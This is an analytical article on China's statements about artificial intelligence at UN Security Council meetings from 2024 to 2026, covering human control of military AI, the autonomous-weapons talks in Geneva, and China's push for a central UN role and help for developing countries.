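# China's statements on artificial intelligence at the UN Security Council, 2024–2025

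## The three meetings and who spoke for China

China set out its views on artificial intelligence (AI) at three meetings of the United Nations Security Council, on 21 October 2024, 19 December 2024 and 24 September 2025. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, spoke at both 2024 meetings, and Ma Zhaoxu, the executive vice foreign minister, spoke in 2025. Both men argued that AI must remain under control, that the UN should lead in governing it, that poorer countries should share in its benefits, and that governments should stop putting up barriers to technology.

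### What the Council can do

The Security Council is the UN body responsible for international peace and security. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten members elected by the General Assembly for two-year terms. Any permanent member can veto a draft resolution on a matter of substance by voting against it. The US delegate gave a recent example at the October 2024 meeting (UN Security Council, *9753rd meeting*, 2024). Earlier that year, she said, Russia had vetoed a resolution proposed by the United States and 65 other countries that called on states not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit.

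China gave its AI speeches at Security Council meetings at which the Council decided nothing. The Council holds many such meetings, though its power lies in its decisions, which UN members must carry out under the Charter. The General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, can mostly only make recommendations.

A briefing and an open debate differ mainly in who may speak. In a briefing, the Council hears officials or experts invited by its president, and then its members make statements. An open debate usually begins the same way, but governments outside the Council can also ask to speak. The presidents of Poland and Portugal and the prime ministers of Fiji and the Netherlands, all countries without a Council seat at the time, did so in September 2025, according to the United Nations press summary *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

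Council members take turns holding the presidency for a month. The country holding it can call a meeting on a subject of its choice, circulate a background paper and pick the briefers. Switzerland, the United States and South Korea did this for the three AI meetings, so China was responding to another country's agenda each time.

Sometimes the Council also issues a presidential statement, which the president delivers on behalf of all 15 members. Members adopt it by consensus, without a vote, so any of them, permanent or not, can block it, and the wording tends towards what nobody objects to. Switzerland drafted such a statement for the October 2024 meeting. According to Security Council Report (2024), a research organisation that follows the Council's work, the draft was in the last stage of negotiation until the morning of the meeting, under a "silence procedure", in which a text goes through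 unless a member objects before the deadline.

A national statement is one government's speech, and it is weaker than a resolution or a presidential statement. The other members do not amend it or vote on it, and the government that made it can say something different at the next meeting. China's statements are therefore good evidence of what China wants other governments to hear, but they create no duties for other members, even though China is a permanent member.

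### The meetings

| Date | Format and subject | Chair | Briefers | Speaker for China | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2024 | Briefing on scientific developments | Ignazio Cassis, Swiss foreign minister | Robin Geiss, Jocelyne Bloch, Grégoire Courtine, Amin Awad | Fu Cong | Presidential statement S/PRST/2024/6 |
| 19 December 2024 | Briefing on AI | Antony Blinken, US Secretary of State | António Guterres, Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li | Fu Cong | None recorded |
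| 24 September 2025 | Open debate on AI | Lee Jae Myung, President of South Korea | António Guterres, Yoshua Bengio, Yejin Choi | Ma Zhaoxu | None recorded |

The Swiss meeting was about science in general, with AI as only one topic. Geiss, who directed the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, talked about quantum technology and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could learn and apply knowledge across many fields as people do. He warned that humans might lose control of such AI. Bloch, a neurosurgeon, and Courtine, a neuroscientist, described implants that use AI to decode the brain's signals and reconnect the brain to the spinal cord so that paralysed patients can walk. Courtine said their patients could also steer a drone by thought, and he expected healthy people and perhaps armies to take an interest. Awad, who chaired the foundation council of a Geneva institute on security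 governance, recalled that in the 1991 Gulf War he had a protective suit and antidotes against chemical weapons, while the civilians nearby had neither.

Fu began by listing harms, from online terrorist recruitment to the use of AI in the wars in Gaza and Lebanon. He then argued that technology should serve good ends, that developing countries need help to catch up, and that AI must stay under human control. Next he attacked unnamed "individual countries" that restrict trade in technology. This was the sharpest part of the speech and the longest, at roughly a quarter of the text.

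After the speeches, the Council held its 9754th meeting to issue the presidential statement. The UN Security Council's *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2024) runs to about a page and a half and never mentions artificial intelligence. The Council reaffirms its responsibility for peace and security, takes note of the General Assembly's work on new technologies, and acknowledges that scientific developments must be consistent with international law. It recognises that several fields of science are converging and that this could bring sudden leaps in capability this decade, with good or bad effects on security. The statement also covers women's access to science and the UN's own use of data and foresight. It ends with the closest thing it has to a promise, a commitment to "take into account scientific advances more systematically, where appropriate".

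In a passage that bears directly on China's complaints, the Council stresses the importance of "an open, fair, inclusive and non-discriminatory environment" for science and technology. Ma used similar wording a year later, but the similarity alone does not show that China added the phrase. The passage also mentions "research integrity and security" and technology transfer that is "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms", so a government that controls its exports could quote it just as easily.

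The December meeting dealt with AI alone. Security Council Report's preview, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), listed the questions that the United States had put to members, including how to avoid a patchwork of rules that could hold back innovation and deny poorer countries the benefits of AI. Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, warned of the growing use of AI on the battlefield. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at the technology company Meta, predicted that free, open-source models would come to dominate, and said there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk. Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, asked governments to invest in public research and proposed an international AI research institute. The UN's press summary, *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*, mentions no outcome document.

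This time Fu focused on China's own record. According to the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), he reviewed Chinese policy documents from 2017 onwards and recalled resolution 78/311, the General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building that China had introduced. He then discussed military AI, citing a recent meeting between the Chinese and US presidents in Lima, and closed with three proposals: clear guidelines, better governance measures and more international cooperation. He repeated the complaint about technology barriers, now only as part of the last proposal, and again named no country.

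The South Korean debate drew presidents and prime ministers because it fell during the General Assembly's annual meeting of leaders. Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, told the Council by video that AI might surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years. He added that scientists still did not know how to build systems that would reliably do no harm. Choi, also of Stanford, wanted smaller models that need less data and work in more languages. As before, the press summary does not mention an agreed text.

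Ma Zhaoxu, a senior foreign ministry official, delivered China's statement at that debate. Fu Cong, China's Permanent Representative (ambassador) to the UN, normally speaks for China in the Council. The UN's summary gives Ma's title as Executive Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs, while the Chinese foreign ministry's English account, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), shortens it to Vice Foreign Minister. His rank should not be given too much weight, since many countries sent ministers that week, and China left the speech to Fu at a similar high-level meeting a year later.

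By the ministry's account, Ma called for people-centred AI development, shared access to AI, peaceful and controllable use, and a governance system with the UN as its main channel. He presented these aims in terms of two initiatives of President Xi Jinping, one on AI governance and one on global governance in general. The account reads as more general than either of Fu's statements and mentions no particular wars, though that may partly be because it is a summary.

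Ma also said that the Council was "duty-bound to assist in global AI governance". That puts China on one side of a disagreement among members over whether the Council should take up AI at all. Russia told the December 2024 meeting that "we do not regard the Security Council as the appropriate platform" for the subject, because AI is a global matter and the Council has only 15 members. Two months earlier, Fu had supported "the gradual inclusion of science and technology in the Council's work". Still, "gradual" and "assist" imply a modest role for the Council, with most of the work left to other parts of the UN.

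### Before and after

Fu told the October 2024 meeting that China had "spearheaded the efforts" behind the Council's first discussion of emerging technologies, in 2021. He probably meant a meeting on 17 May 2021, when China held the Council's presidency. Security Council Report lists it as an Arria-formula meeting, an informal meeting that members organise outside the Council's official programme. The earliest formal meeting on that list, about technology and peacekeeping, took place three months later. So Fu's claim seems fair if informal meetings count.

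The Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, under the United Kingdom's presidency. Zhang Jun, Fu's predecessor as ambassador, spoke for China. He called AI a double-edged sword, as Fu did at both of the 2024 meetings, and proposed general principles for governing it, including safety, controllability and peaceful use. Much of what China said afterwards elaborates on that speech. Another preview, Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), counts the US-chaired briefing as the second formal meeting on AI and the South Korean debate as the third. It excludes the Swiss meeting because that meeting was about science.

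Fu spoke on AI in the Council twice more in 2026. Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that France convened the meeting of 23 September as that month's president, and that its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. Bengio briefed the Council again, now as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI. The other briefers all ran AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Altman and Amodei both asked for common international standards for testing advanced systems and for a way to report AI incidents across borders, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Fu's speech focused on every country's right to choose its own AI technology and on keeping final military decisions with people, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language summary, *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类*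 (2026).

Latvia convened the open debate of 24 November 2026, during its first presidency of the Council. Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, chaired it (Valsts prezidenta kanceleja, *TIEŠRAIDE*, 2026). The debate was about conflict resolution in an age of rapid technological change, and covered drones and disinformation as well as AI. Fu mostly repeated established positions, but added that because technology leaves less time between receiving information and acting on it, governments should take care to leave enough room for diplomacy.

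### How far the texts can be trusted

The best sources for Fu's 2024 speeches are the Council's verbatim records, S/PV.9753 and S/PV.9821. But Fu spoke in Chinese, so the English is the UN's translation, and both records are labeled "Provisional" because delegations can still send in corrections.

China's foreign ministry published its own English version of the October speech as *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (Fu 2024). The substance is the same, but the wording often differs. Where the UN's translators wrote "small gardens and high walls", the ministry's version has "small yard and high fence", the American phrase for narrow but strict technology controls, which makes it much clearer whose policy Fu was attacking. In his closing appeal, the UN is a "main channel" for governing science and technology in the UN's English, and the "main platform"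 in the ministry's. The official record for December also has "main channel", and its difference from the ministry's October text more likely comes from the translators than from China raising its demands between the two meetings.

Ma's speech is harder to quote. The ministry's English page summarizes it in the third person. The UN's press summary gives him one sentence and carries a notice that it is not an official record. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) is a fuller source, but it is an automatic transcript, which the UN warns is also not official, and it contains errors such as "Joshua Vencio" for Yoshua Bengio. It is adequate for following the course of the debate but a poor basis for any argument that depends on a single word.

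The accounts of the 2026 speeches come from Xinhua, China's state news agency, which chose what to include. Its English report on the November debate, *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), does not mention human control of AI. The longer Chinese report, *中方强调应妥善使用和治理新兴科技* (2026), includes Fu's call for AI to remain under human control at all times. Someone who read only the English report might have concluded that China had dropped the point.

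## Military AI and autonomous weapons

China's diplomats repeatedly emphasize human control of military AI, meaning that people, not machines, have authority over the use of force. Few governments say they oppose this, but governments disagree about how much control is enough, particularly whether a person must approve each attack or need only be able to stop one. China has used several wordings since 2024, and they imply different answers.

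### What China told the Council

China used its broadest wording first, in October 2024, when Fu told the Council that AI must stay under human control at all times and that "machines' autonomous killing must be prevented". Taken literally, that makes no exception for a weapon that an operator could switch off.

In the same speech, Fu blamed "AI-driven algorithms and remote manipulation" for civilian casualties in Gaza and Lebanon. He named no army, though he can only have meant Israel's. "Remote manipulation" probably referred to the pagers and radios that had exploded across Lebanon the month before. People set those off, so autonomy was not the problem. Fu was objecting to the use of technology in breach of international humanitarian law. China has generally been clearer about this kind of misuse than about which weapons nobody should have.

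In December Fu dropped the phrase about killing machines. According to the UN Security Council record, he asked all countries, "in particular the major Powers", to be prudent with military AI, respect each other's security concerns and avoid an arms race. He wanted the technology to be reliable and to stay under human control, and he opposed the "misuse, abuse and proliferation" of AI weapons. A government could agree to all of this without giving up any weapons. The appeal to major powers also covers China, since Fu called it "a major AI Power" in the same speech.

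Ma returned to the subject in September 2025, when he called on states to prevent lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention. This seems narrower than Fu's first wording, because a weapon arguably does not operate "without human intervention" if an operator is watching and could intervene, even if the operator does nothing. The English wording of his statement comes from a summary, though, so the difference may be smaller than it looks.

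Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament, gave a fuller statement on 15 June 2026 at informal UN exchanges on military AI. According to Fudan University's summary, *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026), he called the military use of AI an irreversible trend and asked for all relevant weapon systems to remain under human control at all times. He also wanted any rules to be based on consensus, and the UN to play "an appropriate role". This is weaker than the "main channel" role China wants for the UN on AI in general, and may mean that China wants less UN involvement when the subject is its own armed forces.

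China's wording changed again in September 2026. Xinhua reports that Fu asked states to ensure that humans always hold final decision-making power, and that he opposed using AI weapons for indiscriminate attacks or deliberate attacks on civilians. The wording on human decisions is the closest China has come since October 2024 to requiring a person to decide on each strike.

### The 2021 and 2022 papers

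China set out its position in more detail before any of these speeches, in papers for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty, negotiated and reviewed in Geneva, restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Each of its five protocols covers one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*).

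China's position paper of December 2021 covers military AI as a whole. In it, China asked governments, especially major powers, to develop the technology with restraint and not to seek absolute military advantage. It said that governments should not use military AI to start wars or pursue hegemony, and that they should assess the risks of what they build. It also said that people should keep control of weapon systems and remain responsible for the results. Most of these principles reappear in Fu's speech of December 2024. China did not name a type of weapon that states should ban.

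In a working paper of July 2022, China divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. It listed five characteristics of the unacceptable kind, the same five it had used in 2018 to define lethal autonomous weapons in general.

An example helps show what the list would cover. Suppose an operator sends an attack drone to a stretch of road. Its software picks out a military vehicle and the drone dives at it without anyone's approval, but the operator can call the drone back until the last moment.

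| Characteristic | What China means by it | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the whole mission | Probably not, because the operator can step in |
| Impossible to terminate | Nobody can stop it once it has started | No |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, setting and target | No, if it can reliably tell military vehicles from civilian ones |
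| Evolution | It learns by itself and gains abilities beyond what people expected | No, if its software is fixed |

China presented the list as open-ended and did not say whether a weapon needs all five characteristics to be unacceptable. One alone can hardly be enough, since lethality by itself would rule out rifles. The most natural reading is that all five must be present, and on that reading the drone is not unacceptable, because it has a recall button.

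China considered a weapon acceptable only if it always remained under human control, however autonomous it was. The weapon also had to be secure, credible, reliable and manageable, and people had to be able to suspend it at any time. Finally, it had to comply with humanitarian law, which requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions. The drone could also meet these conditions if its software is good enough.

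If the enemy jams the radio link, the operator can no longer suspend the drone, so it fails China's test for acceptable weapons. But it doesn't meet China's definition of unacceptable weapons either, because it neither kills indiscriminately nor teaches itself new abilities. This case is realistic, since jamming is one of the main reasons armies want drones that can finish an attack by themselves.

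Fu's October 2024 wording would prohibit the drone because it would kill autonomously. Ma's wording would probably allow it while the link works. Under the September 2026 wording, the answer depends on whether being able to veto the attack counts as holding the final decision, which Fu did not specify.

Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, called China's approach "strategic ambiguity" in 2018. That April, China's delegation in Geneva had said that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons but not their development. Kania worried that China could use this position to put pressure on other militaries while keeping its own options open. The 2022 list further supports her argument. It describes a weapon that nobody can stop, that kills regardless of target and that changes in ways its makers did not foresee. China would give up almost nothing by banning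 such a weapon, because it would be of little use to any commander and humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks.

China's paper defines the banned category of autonomous weapons so narrowly that nearly everything depends on its rules for acceptable weapons, which are the most general part of the paper. Many governments that want a treaty, like China, favour two tiers, with a ban on some autonomous weapons and limits on the rest. A narrow ban might also be the only kind that military powers would sign.

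### Guterres, Russia and the United States

UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for much stricter limits than China did. In December 2024 he asked states to agree on new prohibitions and restrictions by 2026, and in September 2025 he repeated the call for a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons "operating without human control", according to the United Nations transcript. He argued that AI was already weakening human control over the use of force, since armies had reportedly used algorithms in life-and-death decisions, and that an AI arms race would lead to misunderstanding and mistakes. His language resembles China's, but his 2024 speech listed "relying on AI to select or engage targets autonomously" among the uses of AI that violate international law, which covers a drone that does this even if a human can recall it.

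Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, told the same 2024 meeting that it was "still premature" to discuss rules of responsible behaviour for weapons that use AI. He pointed out that the expert group in Geneva had not agreed even on basic terms. He also objected to moving the subject to other forums, where he thought certain states would impose their own approaches. His first argument is somewhat circular, because the Geneva group works by consensus and Russia can help to keep the terms unsettled.

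The United States preferred voluntary guidelines. Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, said that his government had persuaded nearly 60 others to commit to guidelines under which senior officials would oversee military AI and armed forces would use it in line with humanitarian law. China is not among them. Blinken wanted rules because a malfunctioning weapon could start a war by accident. He also said that nobody could fully predict where AI was going, which is an argument for guidelines that governments can revise quickly. Opponents of a treaty often also argue that humanitarian law already covers these weapons.

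American policy has since become looser. In September 2026 the Washington Post reported that the US Defense Department was rewriting its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires human judgement in checking such systems. President Trump had ordered the revision in June with a 90-day deadline, but the government had not published a new version by late September, according to Tan's (2026) summary of the Post's story for Xinhua, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*.

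### Votes and summits

China's record outside the Council is mixed. In December 2023 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Russia voted against it and China abstained. The resolution was mild, stressing that the international community urgently needed to address the problem and asking the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. China's abstention fits its preference for handling the issue in Geneva, where, unlike in the Assembly, decisions need its consent.

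A year later China voted for a resolution on military AI introduced by South Korea and the Netherlands. South Korea's delegate told the UN Security Council that 165 states had supported the draft in committee. Only Russia and North Korea opposed it. So China was willing to have the General Assembly discuss military AI, but this resolution too asked for views and a report and set no limits on weapons.

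South Korea and the Netherlands also started a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. China and the United States both endorsed the "call to action" at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. China did not endorse the more detailed "blueprint for action" at the second, in Seoul in September 2024, though about 60 countries did. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither China nor the United States was among them. None of these documents was legally binding.

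China may agree to general statements but hold back as they become more specific. It may also object to who writes them. Three months after Seoul, Fu told the Council that China opposed "imposing on others rules formulated by a small number of countries". Both explanations could be true, but the second cannot account for everything, since the same hosts ran the summit in The Hague and China signed there.

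### The Geneva talks

The best test of that objection is in Geneva, where every party to the weapons convention has a say. In 2023 the parties told their expert group to work out the elements of an "instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding. By September 2025, 42 countries were ready to negotiate based on the group's draft, and a year later more than 70 were, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

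The group agreed on a weaker text in September 2026. On the last day, the Post found, American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed. These would have required weapons to work predictably and reliably, users to take ethics into account, and people to review AI-identified targets before a strike. The deletions were made in a closed session, with the UN's cameras off and no civil society observers in the room. Tan adds that the two countries each brought about ten lawyers, and that small delegations could not keep up with the changes. The deletions went against China's 2022 position, which includes reliability among its conditions for an acceptable weapon. The Post's sources blamed the United States and Russia for the deletions, not China.

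The next decision was up to the convention's review conference, which met from 16 November 2026 until the morning of 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol by the end of that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable ending in 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

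They did not get one. Magnus Løvold, who works for a legal advocacy group that favours a treaty, followed the drafting closely. According to his *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the majority made concessions throughout Friday night. A "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", to which Russia reportedly objected, but by half past three both were gone. The parties finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They have until 2028 to do so, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and have not promised that it will be binding. Guterres's deadline will therefore pass without a treaty, or even formal negotiations on one.

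Løvold holds the United States and Russia jointly responsible. But diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans were looking for a compromise while Russia was deliberately stalling.

China was on neither side of that quarrel. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), the Guardian listed China among the states that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. This puts China closer to the majority than either the United States or Russia, and it is the best evidence that China means what it says about autonomous weapons, but it is still fairly weak. The same list includes "European and NATO states", yet the Guardian also named Britain, France and Germany among the countries that resisted being bound by new law, so "willingness" must cover a wide range of views. And because Russia was certain to object, China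 could be agreeable without having to show which weapons it would accept limits on.

China also supports decision-making by consensus, which made the result possible because Russia could stop the other 127 parties alone. Shen had asked for governance by consensus in June. On 24 November, three days after the conference ended, Fu again told the Security Council that AI must always remain under human control. Xinhua's report of the speech does not mention Geneva or a treaty.

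### China's own programmes

Meanwhile, China is buying and building military AI on a large scale. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a Georgetown University study by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, examined 343 contracts for AI-related equipment that the Chinese military awarded in 2020. The contracts covered autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis and automatic target recognition, among other uses. They are better evidence of what the military wants than of whether the equipment works.

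In October 2025 Reuters described Chinese patents, research papers and procurement notices for robot dogs and for drone swarms that track targets together. It also reported that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a vehicle that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and could carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. China had displayed uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and submarines at a military parade in Beijing that September.

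This work is in tension with Fu's appeals against an arms race, because autonomous weapons need target recognition and swarming, and a commander could later remove the human approval step by changing the software. But it does not prove that China has fielded a weapon that chooses and attacks people without human approval, and it does not contradict the 2022 paper, which permits a high degree of autonomy. Other countries are doing similar work. ABC News reports that, according to activists, drones able to strike independently have already been used in some wars on a limited scale, but not yet widely.

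### Nuclear weapons

China made its most specific commitment on military AI on 16 November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Fu and Blinken both cited this at the Council a month later and gave substantially the same account. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same pledge, and an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it in May 2024.

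The affirmation covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so both countries can still use AI in the systems that detect missiles, pass on warnings and advise leaders. If software wrongly reported an incoming attack and a president ordered a launch because of it, a human would still have made the decision. The two leaders also set up no way to verify compliance. Still, China and the United States agree on very little about nuclear arms, and they explicitly ruled out the most alarming use of AI.

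Two years later, during the week of the Geneva conference, the United States said that Xi and Trump had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, according to Bot Mutiny. That would extend the idea of human control from nuclear weapons, which neither country expects to use, to drones and other weapons that both are acquiring in large numbers. But the United States did not claim that the two leaders had reached an agreement, and its diplomats in Geneva were still reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

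## A central role for the UN and help for developing countries

China asks far more of the UN on AI in general than on weapons. It wants the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI, where governments would coordinate their policies and agree on common rules and technical standards. It also wants developing countries to get enough training, equipment and data to take part.

### The argument

China argues that a handful of governments should not write the rules for AI, because it affects every country, including those that will never build an advanced model. Fu told the Council in December 2024 that the UN should coordinate work on the main questions about AI's development and security because it was the "most universal, representative and authoritative" organization of governments. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) put the same idea in terms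 of sovereign equality, saying that every country, whatever its size or wealth, has a right to develop AI, to take part in decisions about it and to share the benefits.

This argument is stronger on who should have a say than on whether the rules would work. Few countries build the most advanced AI systems, so a rule that only the United States and China accepted could do far more than one accepted only by the other 191 UN members. Switzerland's delegate made a related point in December 2024, when he said that the leading AI countries sat on the Council and had a special responsibility.

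Fu gave two reasons for helping developing countries, fairness and security. Fairness is a concern because a seat at the UN is of limited use to a government with nobody who can assess a draft standard. On security, Fu said in October 2024 that countries long excluded from technological progress "can easily become weak links in global security". For example, a gang could run AI-assisted fraud against people worldwide from a country whose police cannot trace it. The security argument is more useful in the Security Council because it gives rich countries a selfish motive to help.

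The digital gap between Africa and the rest of the world is large. Ahmed Attaf, Algeria's foreign minister, said at the September 2025 debate that internet coverage was 38% in Africa and over 68% worldwide. He said Africa had 18% of the world's people but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data.

Fu and Ma both traced China's position to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, highlights two of the initiative's principles: respect for national sovereignty in the use of AI, and the development of AI as a global public good under the UN. These can be hard to combine, because sharing a public good usually requires common rules, which sovereignty lets each government decline.

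The second of Fu's three December proposals was more practical. He asked for systems to assess and test the risks of AI, and for "hierarchical management by category", which presumably means sorting AI systems by type and risk, with stricter rules for riskier ones. Software that runs a power grid might need more checks than a translation app, for example. The European Union's AI law works on a similar principle. Fu also wanted better laws, training for people who work with AI, and protection against hacking and data fraud. But he did not name any categories, or say who would test the systems or what would happen to those that failed. He probably expected each government to handle this at home, since he gave the UN only a coordinating role.

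As evidence that China already does so, Fu cited its 2017 plan for developing AI, a 2021 code of ethics and a 2023 regulation on generative AI, which he called the first of its kind. These give China's advice some weight, as many governments had no such rules at the time. They are also less neutral than he made them sound, because the 2023 regulation requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Managing the risks of AI in China therefore includes controlling the political content these services produce.

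### The Council's part

China supports a real but narrow role for the Security Council on AI. Ma called that role "indispensable" at a debate in September 2025, according to the United Nations transcript. He said the Council should explore how peacekeepers and peacebuilders could use AI. He also said it should watch for misuse by terrorists, extremists and international criminal networks, and promote a joint response. Neither task would restrict governments' own use of AI. Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirč Musar, wanted more at the same debate, including regular briefings from the Secretary-General on AI developments that affect security.

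Russia's delegate repeated in 2025 that AI as a general topic did not fit the Council's mandate, and added that Western states were overrepresented there. The second claim has some basis, since six of the 15 members at the time belonged to NATO, which accounts for only about a sixth of UN members. Russia's veto protects it from being outvoted, but Western members and their allies had chaired every formal AI meeting until then. Russia wanted cyberattacks that use AI to go to a separate UN body on digital security that is open to every country.

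He also asked the Council not to mistake this for opposition to the UN as a whole. Russia supports a coordinating role for the UN, as a counterweight to what it calls non-inclusive formats, such as the summits on responsible military AI. On the UN's role, Russia and China agree that it should be the main channel and disagree only about whether the Council should be involved. They may also differ on risk categories. Russia's delegate complained that Western proposals divided uses of AI into good and bad, and asked who would decide which was which.

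### The American reversal

In December 2024 the United States wanted more from the Council than China did. Blinken told members to use their collective power to "help set, update and eventually enforce" international norms on AI, according to the UN Security Council record. He presented this as the next stage of work the United States was already leading. It had introduced the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, 78/265, launched a network of national AI safety institutes to develop common tests, and signed a treaty on AI and human rights with the European Union and nine other countries.

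Nine months later, under President Trump, the United States took nearly the opposite position. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke right after Ma and said that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI. He argued that broad over-regulation stifles innovation, concentrates power and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny and conquest. He preferred to rely on free citizens, cooperation between leaders and the independence of nations.

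There are good arguments for this view. A world body that could decide who may build advanced AI would have enormous power, and governments that censor the press and spy on their critics would have votes in it. With national rules, countries can see the results of each other's bad regulation and do something else, which a single global rule wouldn't allow. The UN is also slow. The Geneva conference on autonomous weapons gave itself until 2028 just to develop an instrument, while AI systems change within months.

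Kratsios also offered developing countries American technology. The United States planned to export "full-stack" packages, which would supply the different layers of AI technology together so that partners could build their own AI systems. A government that needs better hospitals may well prefer getting a working system now to taking part in a long negotiation.

However, the speech was somewhat beside the point as a reply to Ma. Ma had asked for standards based on broad consensus and had welcomed two UN bodies that can study and discuss AI but cannot give orders. "Centralized control" better describes what Blinken's enforcement might have become. Kratsios also did not explain what a country should do when a model built abroad helps someone attack it. He wanted American AI to become the "global gold standard", which would also leave many countries using technology on terms they had not helped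 write. Even the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic later asked the Council for common standards.

The Trump administration still accepts some international agreements. The Washington Examiner opinion article *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) describes a consensus statement of 2 September 2026 in which innovation ministers from the Group of 20 major economies, including China, supported pro-innovation policies and workforce development. This suggests that the United States will still agree to general principles if the group is small enough and the principles do not hinder its companies.

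### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's role as the main channel for AI governance became more definite in August 2025, when the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. World leaders had committed to both a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology. The panel assesses the evidence, and all governments can discuss policy at the Dialogue.

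China supported both the panel and the Dialogue from the start. Ma praised the resolution at the Council and again the next day, at the meeting that launched the Dialogue. In May 2026 Fu asked a China-organized group of countries to help the two bodies reach broad consensus and produce practical results. The panel was at work by September 2026, when Bengio briefed the Council as its co-chair. But in their speeches, neither Ma nor Fu offered either body money or staff, or suggested a particular risk for it to examine. Still, the clear contrast with Kratsios's speech allows China to present itself as the UN's defender while committing little so far.

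### Training and other help

China has been more forthcoming with schemes it runs itself. Their diplomatic basis is resolution 78/311, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus in July 2024. Russia helped draft it as part of a group that China had brought together, and the United States joined the consensus. Pakistan's defence minister later called it the first multilaterally agreed blueprint for AI capacity-building.

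That September, China published an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan with what Fu called "five visions and ten actions". In it, China promises help with infrastructure, industry, training, data and safety. A year later, Ma said the plan had benefited areas including healthcare, drug research, farming, education and disaster warning. He gave no figures, so the claim is hard to assess.

By May 2026, according to Fu, the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which China leads with Zambia, had held four open meetings and three workshops in China, bringing together nearly 200 representatives of member states. It was about to hold another workshop in Zhejiang province with the UN's department of economic and social affairs, for countries in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. This activity is real but small in scale. If each representative attended one workshop,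 the workshops averaged fewer than 70 participants.

China then made two larger promises. In September 2025, Ma told the Council that China would provide developing countries with 200 programmes on AI and the digital economy. He set no deadline, and a "programme" could be anything from a short seminar to a degree. In July 2026, Xi pledged 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is 1,000 a year, or seven or eight for each member of the Group of 77, the UN's main bloc of developing countries. By comparison, Pakistan plans to train a million people under its national AI policy.

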